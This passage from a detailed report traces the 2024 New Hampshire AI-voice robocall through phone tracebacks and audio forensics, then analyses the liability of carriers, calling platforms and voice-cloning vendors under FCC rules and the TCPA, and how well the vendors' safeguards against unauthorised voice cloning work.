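The signature is most useful to investigators because it saves time. If it reaches the recipient's carrier intact, that carrier can read the signer's name at once instead of waiting for each company in the chain to reply. Investigators can also use it to check those replies. The Industry Traceback Group identified a signer in 70 per cent of its 2024 tracebacks and found that the signer matched the originating carrier in 55 per cent. In 336 tracebacks, the call had an A-level attestation from a carrier other than the one identified as its origin, and the group found nine carriers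 that had signed such calls but that nobody had named as part of the path. Some of these mismatches may be innocent, since one carrier can sign on another's behalf, but investigators can use them to decide where to ask again.

The grade is much less reliable than the signer's name. The FCC cites a figure from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, that 48 per cent of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Both organisations were lobbying for changes to the rules, but the Industry Traceback Group's mismatches and the FCC's own experience with Lingo also suggest that an A is weak evidence that the displayed number is genuine. The signature is still fairly strong evidence of which carrier signed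 the call, because it depends on cryptography rather than on the carrier's diligence.

### Where the trail breaks

Tracebacks have traditionally stalled at foreign carriers. The FCC's 24-hour rule binds domestic companies, and a traceback that reaches the border may yield only the name of the foreign company that sent the call into the United States. The American carrier that receives the call usually signs it with a C, which identifies only the point of entry. The FCC told Congress that robocallers inside the country also route calls through foreign internet phone companies, which makes the calls harder for American law enforcement to trace. Many of these companies have only a few staff, rented servers and a virtual office.

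Recent figures suggest that the border matters less than it did. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of tracebacks concerned calls from abroad, based on material that the Industry Traceback Group filed early that year. Rupy is a telecoms lawyer who helped develop the group and later represented Lingo in the FCC's investigation, so he has an interest in showing that the industry's efforts work. The figure also depends on which calls the group chooses to trace and where they appear to begin.

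Fraudsters have become better at making calls appear domestic. One tool they use is the SIM box, which holds many mobile SIM cards and turns internet calls into what look like ordinary mobile calls. This bypasses the signature checks and hides the earlier part of the call's path. The Industry Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024. But criminals abroad need the box and someone to look after it to be in the United States, where the police can find both.

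STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet protocol, so a call that crosses older equipment can arrive without its signature. Investigators can still trace the call, because carriers on older networks also keep call records, but they lose the shortcut the signature provides and the means of checking what carriers tell them. In May 2026, the FCC proposed that carriers block unsigned internet-based calls at every point in the path, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The FCC also proposed that intermediate carriers sign unsigned calls that reach them from older networks. That signature would show where the call joined the newer network, but investigators would still need the older carriers' records to find out where it began.

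Some carriers ignore the group's requests. In 2024 it counted 77 that had ignored three or more. More carriers were also replying that they could not find the call in their records, which meets the deadline but does not help the trace. The FCC can have persistent offenders cut off from the network, but that does not recover the missing name. Carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in an FCC database, so investigators should at least know who the silent company is. But the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (July 2026) puts the database at more than 11,000 filings, and Rupy reports that some of them use stolen company identities. The group has also found impostors registering web addresses similar to those of real carriers.

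A traceback can fail to identify the caller even when every company cooperates. In about 7 per cent of the tracebacks completed in 2024, the originating carrier's customer claimed that someone had broken into its account or phone system and used it to make the calls. If the claim is true, the traceback has led to another victim. Investigators then need login records and payment details, and the case becomes an ordinary hacking investigation. Some customers will also make the claim falsely, because it is hard to disprove quickly.

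### From the recording to the model

Investigators can start tracing the audio from the characteristic errors that speech engines make. An engine may handle the pauses between words oddly or leave faint regularities in the sound that no human voice would produce. A listener cannot hear most of these, but researchers can train software on samples from many engines to identify which engine's output a new recording most resembles.

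Pindrop analysed the fake Biden message within days of the calls. It removed silence and noise, split the rest into 155 quarter-second segments, and scored each for signs of synthesis. It then compared the recording with samples from more than 120 speech engines and identified ElevenLabs as the likely source, with a stated probability above 99 per cent. Pindrop sells this kind of analysis, so it had a reason to publicise a confident result, but Carpenter's account confirmed the finding.

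A match of this kind is easiest when the true source is already in the library, which researchers call the closed-set problem. Investigators usually face the open-set problem, in which the recording may come from an engine outside the library and the right answer may be "none of these". Pindrop researchers Klein, Tak and Khoury (2025) tested this in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*. When they set their best system to accept 95 per cent of clips from known engines, it also accepted about 8 per cent of clips from unknown engines as coming from known ones.

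That is a good result, but the chance that a match is right can be well below 92 per cent, because it depends on how many of the clips come from familiar engines. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 clips, 900 of them from unfamiliar engines. At these rates the system would accept 95 of the 100 familiar clips and about 75 of the unfamiliar ones, so more than four in ten of its matches would name an engine that did not produce the recording. The share of false matches would be much smaller if most of the clips came from a few popular services. A library also goes out of date, because new engines appear constantly and companies update old ones. Phone calls make matching harder still, because the network discards much of the detail in a recording before the victim hears it.

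Acoustic analysis is therefore more useful for identifying which company to approach than for proving a case. Investigators next need the vendor's account records. A company that runs a voice model on its own servers can log the script, the time, the uploaded voice sample, and the customer's email address, payment card and IP address. Finding the exact words of a fraudulent call in those logs would be far stronger evidence than any resemblance in the sound. On 26 January 2024, five days after the robocall, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the user who made the recording. If that report is correct, the company found the account before investigators had traced the call to Kramer through phone records.

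A vendor's logs may not identify who generated the voice. The customer may have signed up with a false name and a stolen card. If another business resells the model through its own website, the vendor may see only the reseller's account, and investigators must serve a second demand on the reseller. The vendor may also have deleted the logs. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer, no company has a record of what the model produced.

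A watermark could shorten the search. Some vendors add a pattern to their audio that people cannot hear but a detector can use to identify the engine. In principle, the pattern could also identify the customer's account. But it has to survive the phone network, and sometimes being re-recorded by a second phone held up to the first, and an adversary can try to remove it. The absence of a watermark proves nothing, because many engines don't add one. Investigators generally need the vendor's detector to read a watermark.

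### How the two trails reached Kramer

The FCC's orders make it possible to follow the New Hampshire investigation almost day by day.

| Date (2024) | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Voters receive the calls, and some ring Sullivan | The number is false |
| 22 January | Sullivan complains to the attorney general | A witness, and a number to trace |
| 26 January | Bloomberg reports that ElevenLabs has suspended an account | The likely source of the voice |
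| 31 January | The Industry Traceback Group answers an FCC subpoena | Lingo originated calls that it had received from Life |
| 6 February | The FCC sends Lingo a cease-and-desist letter; the state attorney general and a task force of attorneys general send theirs to Life | Public pressure on the companies |
| 7 February | Life answers an FCC subpoena | Voice Broadcasting ran the calls, and its client was Kramer |
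| 23 February | Carpenter tells NBC News that he made the recording for Kramer | The maker of the voice, and a second witness against Kramer |
| 29 February | Federal and state investigators interview Kramer | His own explanation of his choices |
| 20 March | Kramer and Carpenter answer subpoenas | Emails, texts and payment records |

The traceback took at most ten days and got as far as Life, but it did not identify Kramer. Life's answer on 7 February named him as the client and included the emails in which he ordered the calls. The FCC therefore had Kramer's name 16 days before the magician Carpenter went public, although news coverage at the time made it seem that Carpenter had exposed him.

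The investigators were fortunate. Every company they needed was in the United States. Life and Voice Broadcasting shared an owner, so one subpoena produced the records of both. Lingo had carried fewer than half the calls, but the campaign had a single source, so tracing one path was enough to find it. Above all, Kramer had placed the order under his own name with a company that kept his emails. If he had used a false name and a hacked account, the traceback might have ended at an unwitting business with an insecure phone system.

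The audio trail could also have led to Kramer. With ElevenLabs' records, investigators could probably have found Carpenter, who had Kramer's messages and a payment from Kramer's father. The FCC's orders do not describe anyone taking that route. In the FCC's case, investigators had already identified Kramer from the phone companies' records, and they used the audio evidence to establish how he had made the message.

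A call record shows only that a call took place, so the FCC needed other evidence to prove intent. The emails to Voice Broadcasting showed that Kramer himself had supplied Sullivan's number, which ruled out a technician entering the wrong caller ID. They could not show why he had chosen it. The FCC relied mostly on the interview of 29 February for that, in which he gave his reasons and called the choice "a deliberate move by me". He also said of the calls, "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately."

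The FCC filled the remaining gaps by inferring that a consultant with Kramer's experience must have known that voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November, and that Sullivan could not take anyone off a list she had never seen. Both inferences are sound, but they would be much harder to draw about an amateur. A more cautious suspect would have left the FCC with no admissions, only the emails, the script and the "shhhhhhh" text to Carpenter. That might still have been enough for a civil fine, but the state could not persuade a criminal jury even with Kramer's admissions.

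### The Rubio impersonation

In June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that resembled a State Department email address for Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The Washington Post reported the scheme in July, citing a State Department cable that attributed the imitation to AI, but officials did not know who was responsible.

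The telephone methods would not have helped much. A Signal message travels encrypted from the sender's device through Signal's servers to the recipient's device, so the Industry Traceback Group would have had no carriers to ask. There was also no attestation to examine, because STIR/SHAKEN applies to phone numbers on calls, and Signal lets users choose any display name.

Signal requires a phone number to open an account, which gives investigators a starting point. A carrier may be able to identify who held the number, unless the impostor rented it for a few minutes from an online service or registered it under a false name. Signal itself can add little. In response to earlier subpoenas, it has produced only the dates an account was created and last connected.

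The remaining evidence is the audio, which may be more useful here than it was in New Hampshire. A recipient who kept the message has a digital file that never passed through the phone network, so more of the engine's traces should survive. If those traces pointed to a commercial service, its logs might identify a customer. If the impostor had used an open model on a private computer, investigators could at best identify the model, which anyone could have downloaded. The sample used to clone the voice would not narrow the search either, because recordings of Rubio's voice are publicly available.

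## When phone carriers and calling platforms are liable

A traceback identifies the companies that handled a call, but handling a fraudulent call does not by itself make a company liable. The FCC can fine a carrier for breaking its rules on signing calls or checking customers, even if the carrier knew nothing about the fraud. State attorneys general and people who received the call can also sue under the TCPA, but they generally have to show that the company placed the call or was involved closely enough for the law to treat it as the caller.

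### The form that Lingo relied on

The FCC's case against Lingo depended on a one-page form. To justify an A attestation, Lingo needed evidence that Life was allowed to use the numbers it displayed. Its only evidence was this form, which Lingo had drafted itself. The form was dated 2 July 2021, two days after the FCC's deadline for carriers to start signing calls. Life certified in the form that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers it used, including numbers from other phone companies. Lingo then gave every call from Life an A attestation.

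Lingo gave two explanations for signing Life's calls with an A. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had done so "inadvertently". A month later, in answer to a subpoena, it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC could not tell which account was accurate but decided that Lingo had apparently broken the rule in either case.

The FCC requires carriers to "fully implement" STIR/SHAKEN, which means following the industry's technical standards. Lingo had no evidence that Life was allowed to use Kathy Sullivan's number, so the FCC treated each A-level attestation as a breach of those standards and a separate violation. It said a carrier could not meet its duty with a "generic, blanket, check-the-box" agreement that passed the whole responsibility to the customer. It added that Lingo seemed to have no practice of checking whether Life's statement was reliable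 or of reviewing it periodically.

The FCC's reading of the standard is the better one, though a carrier could have read it differently in good faith. Lingo could point to one of the standard's examples of how to verify a number, in which the carrier ascertains that the customer is authorised to use it, for instance "by business agreement". Lingo had a business agreement, but the form listed no numbers, and a promise about every number that Life might ever display is poor evidence about any one of them.

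The FCC was less convincing about what proper checks would have achieved. It said at one point that they could have limited the damage, and at another that Lingo would likely have discovered the hoax and prevented its consequences. The first claim is safer. If Lingo had found no link between Life and Sullivan's number, the standard would have required it to give the calls a lower grade, but calls with lower grades still connect. The voters' phone companies might have been more likely to block the calls or label them as suspicious, but nobody at Lingo would necessarily have heard the message.

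### Whether carriers knew what the FCC expected

Nathan Simington, the commissioner who later dissented from Kramer's fine, voted for the proposed penalty against Lingo but objected to how the FCC had reached it. *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (Simington, 2024) said that relying on Life's form was not an unreasonable defence, "because the FCC has never required a higher standard". The FCC had left the details to an industry group, and Lingo had probably met the industry's standards. Other carriers would now wonder whether they needed new contracts with all their clients, what to put in them, and whether a mistake would cost $1,000 a call. Simington accepted that an urgent case might justify setting a standard through a penalty, but he thought the FCC should then start writing a proper rule immediately. Brendan Carr, another commissioner, also warned against "rulemaking through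 enforcement".

Eleven weeks before the New Hampshire calls, however, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2023), a group of 51 attorneys general, had written to Lingo about suspected illegal robocalls on its network. Lingo had received at least 517 traceback notices since about January 2020, more than 173 of them since August 2022. The task force also had data from ZipDX, a conferencing company that runs software for catching robocalls. ZipDX had identified 439 suspicious calls that Lingo had transmitted since August 2022, and Lingo had given about 34 per cent of them an A.

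These figures have limits. Lingo played various roles in the calls behind the traceback notices, and it may only have passed on some of them from another carrier. The 439 calls were only those that one company's software caught. But after the attorneys general told Lingo that it was vouching for suspicious calls, it kept relying on a form that was more than two years old. It is therefore hard to see Lingo as a careful company that misunderstood an unclear rule.

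The letter does not resolve Simington's wider objection, which concerned every carrier in the country, because other carriers could not learn what to do from a private warning to one company. The attorneys general also did not mention Life's form or explain what evidence would have justified an A.

Two years later the FCC largely conceded the point. In April 2026 it acknowledged that it had never required specific measures under its customer-checking rule. In May it named a lack of detail about which practices are allowed as the main cause of improper attestations, and quoted a passage from the industry standard that lets each carrier decide under its own policy what counts as a legitimate right to a number. Simington was therefore right that the standard was vague, although Lingo was a poor example of a company harmed by the vagueness.

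### The Telnyx case

The FCC's next major case raised the same objection more sharply. On 6 and 7 February 2024, people received prerecorded calls supposedly from an FCC "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. Some of the people who answered worked for the FCC. The fraudsters had opened accounts with Telnyx, an internet phone company. They made roughly 1,800 calls in their first day of service before Telnyx noticed and shut them off, according to *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Roth Jackson.

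In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining Telnyx nearly $4.5 million. The law firm Wiley, which had represented Lingo, described this in *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025) as the first enforcement action under the FCC's know-your-customer rule. The FCC had criticised Lingo's customer checks too, but charged it under the call-signing rule. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025), the FCC alleged that Telnyx had not verified its customers' details or looked into discrepancies in them. The FCC also noted that Telnyx had accepted Bitcoin, which helped the customers hide their identities, but did not treat this as a violation.

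Lingo knew who its customer was but had not checked whether the customer had the right to use the number, whereas Telnyx did not really know who its customers were. The lawyers Devine, Bagg and Smith point out in *Client Advisory* that Telnyx stopped the calls within about a day and reported the fraud to the FCC itself. Yet the FCC proposed fining Telnyx more than twice as much as it had proposed fining Lingo, which had already received hundreds of traceback notices.

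The difference comes mostly from the rate. The FCC proposed $2,500 for each Telnyx call, compared with $1,000 for each Lingo call it had verified. Roth Jackson objected that Telnyx had broken the rule at most once or twice, when it accepted the customers, and that the FCC had multiplied this by the number of calls the customers then made. The objection has some force, because a carrier that makes one careless decision cannot control how many calls follow before it notices. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC defended per-call fines by arguing that a per-customer fine would be the same whether the customer made ten illegal calls or ten million.

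Devine and her colleagues also found that the FCC had used the Telnyx notice to set out, for the first time, the customer checks it expected of carriers. Carr, who was now the FCC's chairman, had criticised something very similar in Lingo's case. Telnyx asked the FCC to withdraw the proposed fine. Casem, in *Telnyx pushes for FCC to rescind unfair proposed enforcement order*, argued on the company's behalf that the fine would set a dangerous precedent and hold back innovation in telecoms and voice AI. Simington dissented because he believed that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Jarkesy*, on the constitutional right to a jury trial when a federal agency seeks a fine for securities fraud, prevented him from approving any fine.

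The FCC does not appear to have finalized the Telnyx fine or announced a settlement. A notice of apparent liability is only a proposal, which the company can contest. According to the National Law Review, the FCC has nevertheless cited the notice as an example of "major enforcement action against bad actors" and described it as "finding" that Telnyx's checks were insufficient. Telnyx protested that the FCC had not decided anything against it.

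### The 2026 proposals

In spring 2026 the FCC began the rulemaking that Simington had called for two years earlier. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) covers the checks that originating carriers make on their customers. A second proposal, from May, covers the checks that carriers make on each other and the evidence they need to give a call an A-level attestation.

| Subject | Existing rule | What the FCC proposed or asked about in 2026 |
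|---|---|---|
| Customers | Take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep them from making illegal calls | Collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number; also ask high-volume customers about their intended use |
| Customer records | No period specified | Keep them for four years after the customer leaves |
| Upstream providers | Take "reasonable and effective steps" to keep out high volumes of illegal traffic | Find out who owns and runs them, verify the answers, monitor their calls and drop those that prove to be bad actors |
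| A attestations | Follow the industry standard | Give an A if the carrier assigned the number itself or the customer has a delegate certificate for it |
| Fine for inadequate customer checks | No base amount in the rules | $2,500 for each illegal call |

A delegate certificate is a digital credential that lets a customer prove its right to a number that another company assigned. The four-year record-keeping period matches the time limit for bringing cases over spoofing and intentional robocall violations, so the records should still be available to investigators. The FCC modeled the customer checks on those in banking, though banks must keep their records for five years. It proposed the $2,500 rate but only invited comments on the list of customer details and the four-year period.

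The duties towards upstream providers are more demanding. A carrier would have to speak to at least one owner or leader of the upstream company and check that its address is a real place of business. It would also have to look for signs of a sham, such as a recently created website or AI-generated staff photographs. The FCC reasons that carriers can manage this because its database lists only about 11,000 phone companies, compared with 471 million retail phone connections. It also cites ZipDX figures suggesting that 25 carriers account for 80 per cent of the illegal calls ZipDX analysed. If that is roughly true of the whole network, vetting carriers should be more efficient than vetting callers.

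Carriers earn money from the calls they accept, so they have a financial reason not to examine them closely. The FCC acknowledged that this discourages some carriers from making even basic checks on the companies that send them traffic. In a statement published with the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), Carr said it had become clear that some originating carriers were not vetting their customers enough. In 2024 he had sounded more worried about unfairness to carriers, but the positions are compatible because a written rule would reduce that unfairness.

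The FCC does not appear to have adopted either proposal by early December 2026. In July it still described the May document's definitions as proposed. The robocall rules it adopted in November concern access to phone numbers. Internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications before they can obtain American numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC had also voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to numbers. The upstream-provider rules, if adopted, would take effect no sooner than 12 months after publication.

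The customer checks would probably have done little to stop Kramer. Lingo's customer was Life, an established company that could have supplied every document on the list. Kramer was a client of Life's affiliate and had no dealings with Lingo. The FCC came closer to the problem when it asked whether carriers should collect more information from customers that use dialling platforms with weak checks of their own. The attestation rule would have helped more, because Life could not have obtained a certificate for Sullivan's number and Lingo would have had no basis for an A-level attestation. Identity checks might work better against callers like the fraudsters who used Telnyx, because they had to get past only one company.

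### Who "initiates" a call

Private plaintiffs can't sue Lingo or Voice Broadcasting simply for neglecting the FCC's attestation standards. The League of Women Voters relied instead on the TCPA's ban on artificial-voice calls to home lines, which applies to anyone who "initiates" such a call. Congress did not define "initiates", so the FCC has interpreted it in two rulings.

In a 2013 ruling on telemarketing for Dish Network, the satellite television company, the FCC said that a person initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it. Someone with only a minor role generally does not initiate the call. But a seller who hires a telemarketer can still be vicariously liable if the telemarketer acts as its agent, appears to have its authority, or makes calls that the seller later approves. Because this liability extends from the firm that dials to the client that hired it,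 Kramer could be liable for calls that Voice Broadcasting made, but the rule does not make Voice Broadcasting liable for Kramer's scheme.

The FCC's 2015 ruling deals with the firm in the middle. It kept the 2013 test and added that a company may also count as the caller if it was "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat it as having initiated it. This depends on all the circumstances. Two factors are especially relevant to a calling platform:

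- how far it wilfully enabled fraudulent spoofing, or helped telemarketers to block caller ID, by offering clients the means to do so;
- whether it knowingly allowed clients to use its platform for unlawful purposes.

A platform that lets customers choose the caller ID is not automatically liable, because there are lawful reasons to display a different number. The first factor requires the platform to have wilfully enabled fraud. The second factor matters most to a platform that runs campaigns automatically and says it never looks at them. In *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), a federal court in Wisconsin considered that excuse and wrote that the provider of an autodialling service "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". The court read the 2015 ruling as covering both companies deeply involved in particular calls and those that knowingly let clients make prohibited robocalls.

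### The New Hampshire ruling of March 2025

Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these tests in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), when Voice Broadcasting and Life asked him to dismiss the League's claims against them. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim. McAuliffe decided that they did, but he did not find that either company had broken the law.

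The companies said they had not initiated the calls, and McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that this was correct. He noted that the League might later prove otherwise, since the FCC had written that Voice Broadcasting "had initiated" the calls using Life's equipment. The League had also quoted advertising in which Voice Broadcasting offered to call a list of prospects and play them the client's message. A company that dials the numbers itself seems to meet even the narrower 2013 test.

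McAuliffe then considered whether the two companies might be liable anyway because of what they knew and did. The most damaging allegation was that Voice Broadcasting had suggested the opt-out line, which McAuliffe took as a sign that it knew what the message said. The League also alleged that the company used spoofing technology to conceal its clients' identities, and that Life provided the communications services that made the calls possible. McAuliffe held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue and left the question of what the companies actually knew for a later stage.

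The evidence is stronger against Voice Broadcasting than against Life, which mainly supplied equipment and passed on the calls. The League argued that the two were effectively the same company because they had the same owner. If a court had rejected that argument, Life could have said with some justification that it was only a supplier. McAuliffe did not have to distinguish between the two companies, and the settlement left the question undecided.

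The opt-out line also mattered to the companies' second defence, that the TCPA allows prerecorded political calls to landlines without consent. McAuliffe did not decide whether Kramer's message qualified as a political call, but he pointed out that such calls must still give people a proper way to opt out. The message must offer an automated option, such as pressing a key, within two seconds of identifying the caller. A voicemail must also include a toll-free number that connects to the opt-out system. Kramer's message told people to call Sullivan, which McAuliffe thought plainly inadequate.

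He did not discuss the message's other instruction, to press two. The companies might have argued at trial that this option satisfied the rule for people who answered the phone. They would still have had to explain why the message never identified the caller and why people who received it as a voicemail got a stranger's personal number.

The political exemption may matter more in future. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). If the FCC relaxed them, plaintiffs in cases like this one would have to rely more on other laws. One such law, a New Hampshire statute in the League's suit, covers anyone who makes a campaign call knowing that another person has falsified the caller ID,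 so a plaintiff would not need to show that the platform chose the false number.

### When a carrier can be sued as the caller

A carrier is usually further from the caller than a platform is. Its strongest defence is that it is a common carrier, a business such as a traditional phone company that offers to carry traffic for the public without choosing among customers. The FCC has long taken the view that a common carrier is not liable under the TCPA for what its customers send unless it was highly involved or had actual notice of illegal use and failed to act. Lingo raised this defence in the League's suit but left the case before McAuliffe ruled on the defence.

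The defence makes sense for a company that cannot listen to calls and has no reason to suspect them, but it is weaker when the carrier has received specific warnings. In *Office of the Attorney General v. Smartbiz Telecom*, a 2023 federal case in Florida, the state alleged that Smartbiz had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network. It also alleged that the company kept connecting such calls, profited from them and refused to introduce a way of checking for them. The court refused to dismiss the case. It held that the state had plausibly alleged both high involvement and actual notice, and noted that the calls would not have gone through if Smartbiz had not let them onto its network.

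Courts in West Virginia have reached similar results. In *Hurley v. Messer* (2018), the internet phone companies Callcentric and RingCentral argued that they were merely conduits. The judge let the claim proceed because the plaintiff alleged that they knew about the illegal calls, had the right to control them and permitted them anyway. In *Mey v. All Access Telecom* (2021), another judge refused to dismiss a consumer's claims against carriers that had passed on robocalls. Like the New Hampshire ruling, these decisions only allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove their case.

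Lingo would not necessarily have lost, even though it had more than twice as many notices as Smartbiz. The notices that the attorneys general described concerned other campaigns, such as callers posing as the Social Security Administration or warning of suspicious Amazon charges. The 2015 test refers to involvement in "a specific telephone call", and nobody has shown that Lingo knew about Kramer's message before it went out. The League would have had to argue that a carrier with hundreds of warnings about its traffic in general should be liable for the next illegal call, whoever makes it. The Smartbiz ruling gives that argument some support but does not settle the question.

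The FCC's newer rules also make it harder for carriers to claim that they are neutral conduits that have to carry every call they receive. Carriers must now try to keep illegal callers off their networks and may refuse calls from companies that do not cooperate. On 6 February 2024 the FCC told every American carrier that it could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. These rules do not make a carrier the person who "initiates" a call, however, and a court could decide that it is for the FCC to punish carriers that fail to screen callers.

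Attorneys general can also act against a carrier without settling who made the call. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking some of the rule's provisions. A carrier that ignores repeated warnings risks liability under this rule, and the task force cited it in its letter to Lingo. The rule would not have applied to Kramer's calls, because they were not selling anything.

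### What changed after *McKesson*

The "so involved" test comes from the FCC, and courts no longer have to follow it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited faxes, the lower courts had treated an FCC interpretation of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court held in June 2025 that district judges must interpret the statute themselves, although they should give the agency's view appropriate respect.

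McAuliffe had relied heavily on the FCC's 2013 and 2015 rulings three months earlier. A judge hearing the same case today could still find those rulings persuasive, but a defendant could argue that "initiate", in its ordinary meaning, covers only whoever starts the call. That argument would help carriers more than calling platforms. Lingo and Smartbiz transmitted calls that other companies had started, so a plaintiff would need something like the broader test to hold them liable under this part of the TCPA. Voice Broadcasting ran the campaign that dialled the voters' numbers, so a court could easily find that it initiated the calls in the ordinary sense.

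The decision could also hurt some defendants, because it means courts are not bound by the FCC's view that people with minor roles generally do not initiate a call, or by its long-standing protection for common carriers. A judge might also disagree with the FCC's ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial, but that seems unlikely to help a caller much, because a cloned voice is artificial in almost any ordinary sense of the word.

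Companies that sell AI calling agents, which hold a conversation instead of playing a recording, face the same uncertainty. A vendor that dials the numbers on its own equipment is in much the same position as Voice Broadcasting. If the customer connects the agent to a separate phone service, the vendor may not have placed the call, and a plaintiff would probably have to show that the vendor was closely involved. Relevant facts would include whether the vendor let customers display caller ID numbers without proving they were allowed to use them, and whether it kept serving a customer after complaints.

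Such a vendor would also find it harder to argue that its customer alone was responsible for the content, as Voice Broadcasting argued about Kramer, because an AI agent composes at least some of its words during the call, using software the vendor supplied. This does not prove that anyone at the vendor knew the customer's purpose. But if the vendor keeps transcripts, a plaintiff can ask whether its staff read them and what they did about the complaints.

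## When the maker of the AI model is liable

The phone laws apply to people who place calls, carry them or falsify their numbers. A voice-cloning company does none of these things, so holding it liable requires more general law on negligence, defective products, helping wrongdoers and unfair business practices. None of the New Hampshire cases tested these arguments against ElevenLabs, but enough facts are known to judge how each would probably fare. Much depends on what such a company could have done to prevent the misuse.

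### The safeguards available to a vendor

A customer who clones a voice online uses a model running on the vendor's computers. The vendor can therefore check the customer before cloning starts, refuse particular voices or scripts, and close the account afterwards.

| Measure | How it works | How people get round it | Likely effect on the fake Biden recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | The speaker reads a set sentence aloud, and software compares the voice with the sample | Have a clone from another service read the sentence | An obstacle, since no recording of Biden reading the sentence would have existed |
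| Blocked voices | Software compares each sample with a list of public figures | Clone someone who is not on the list, or distort the sample | Would have stopped it if Biden was on the list and the software recognised him |
| Payment identity | The vendor ties the account to a bank card or identity document | Use a stolen card or false papers | Would not have stopped it, but could have led investigators to Paul Carpenter |
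| Monitoring | Software or staff look for suspicious scripts | Avoid obvious phrases | Uncertain, because the script asked for no money and made no threats |
| Account suspension | The vendor closes the account of a customer who breaks its rules | Open another account | Came too late, after the calls had gone out |

These measures also inconvenience honest customers. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page acknowledges that the company's safeguards sometimes block the wrong people. For instance, someone who has lost her voice to illness may want to rebuild it from old recordings but cannot read a consent sentence aloud. A vendor can handle such cases by hand, but that costs more than a tick-box.

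### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them proceed once they ticked a box or made a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers played it the existing audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement.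 This was the hardest check to fool, though someone could clone the voice on another service and have the clone read the statement.

Most of the companies also learned very little about their customers. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. ElevenLabs charged $5 to make a clone, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. That price would not deter a fraudster, but a payment can leave a record for investigators.

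The test was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that it relied partly on the companies' own answers, which some didn't provide. Because the researchers weren't committing fraud, they also couldn't test how quickly a vendor would notice it. But other testers had similar results. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which tried to clone well-known politicians' voices with six popular tools. About 80 per cent of its 240 attempts produced a convincing fake. The same year, the news outlet Proof examined eight platforms and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent, according to letters to voice-cloning companies published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

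### What the companies have changed

ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it already screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and used a "voice CAPTCHA", a test in which the user has to speak. It was also adding signed metadata to its audio files to show where they came from. The company now says it vets customers when they sign up, uses software and human reviewers to look for abuse, and refers crimes to the police. It also offers the public a tool for detecting its audio. In a statement about the 2026 midterm elections, ElevenLabs said it watermarks its audio in partnership with Google DeepMind.

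The *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) from ElevenLabs, last updated in October, covers people who use ElevenLabs' models through a reseller or another company's app. Even an unsuccessful attempt to break the rules is a violation. These terms give ElevenLabs a clear right to cut off violators' access, but it has to notice the abuse first.

These changes go well beyond a tick-box, but they leave gaps. The safety page mentions technological verification for Professional Voice Cloning, the company's higher-quality tool, but not for its quicker one. Signed metadata would not have reached New Hampshire voters, because it is attached to a file and a phone call transmits only the sound. A watermark in the sound itself is more likely to survive.

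It is also hard to tell how well the measures work. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone blocked voices it had detected, what percentage it had stopped in real time, and how many users it had banned over scams. The company's safety page gives none of these figures.

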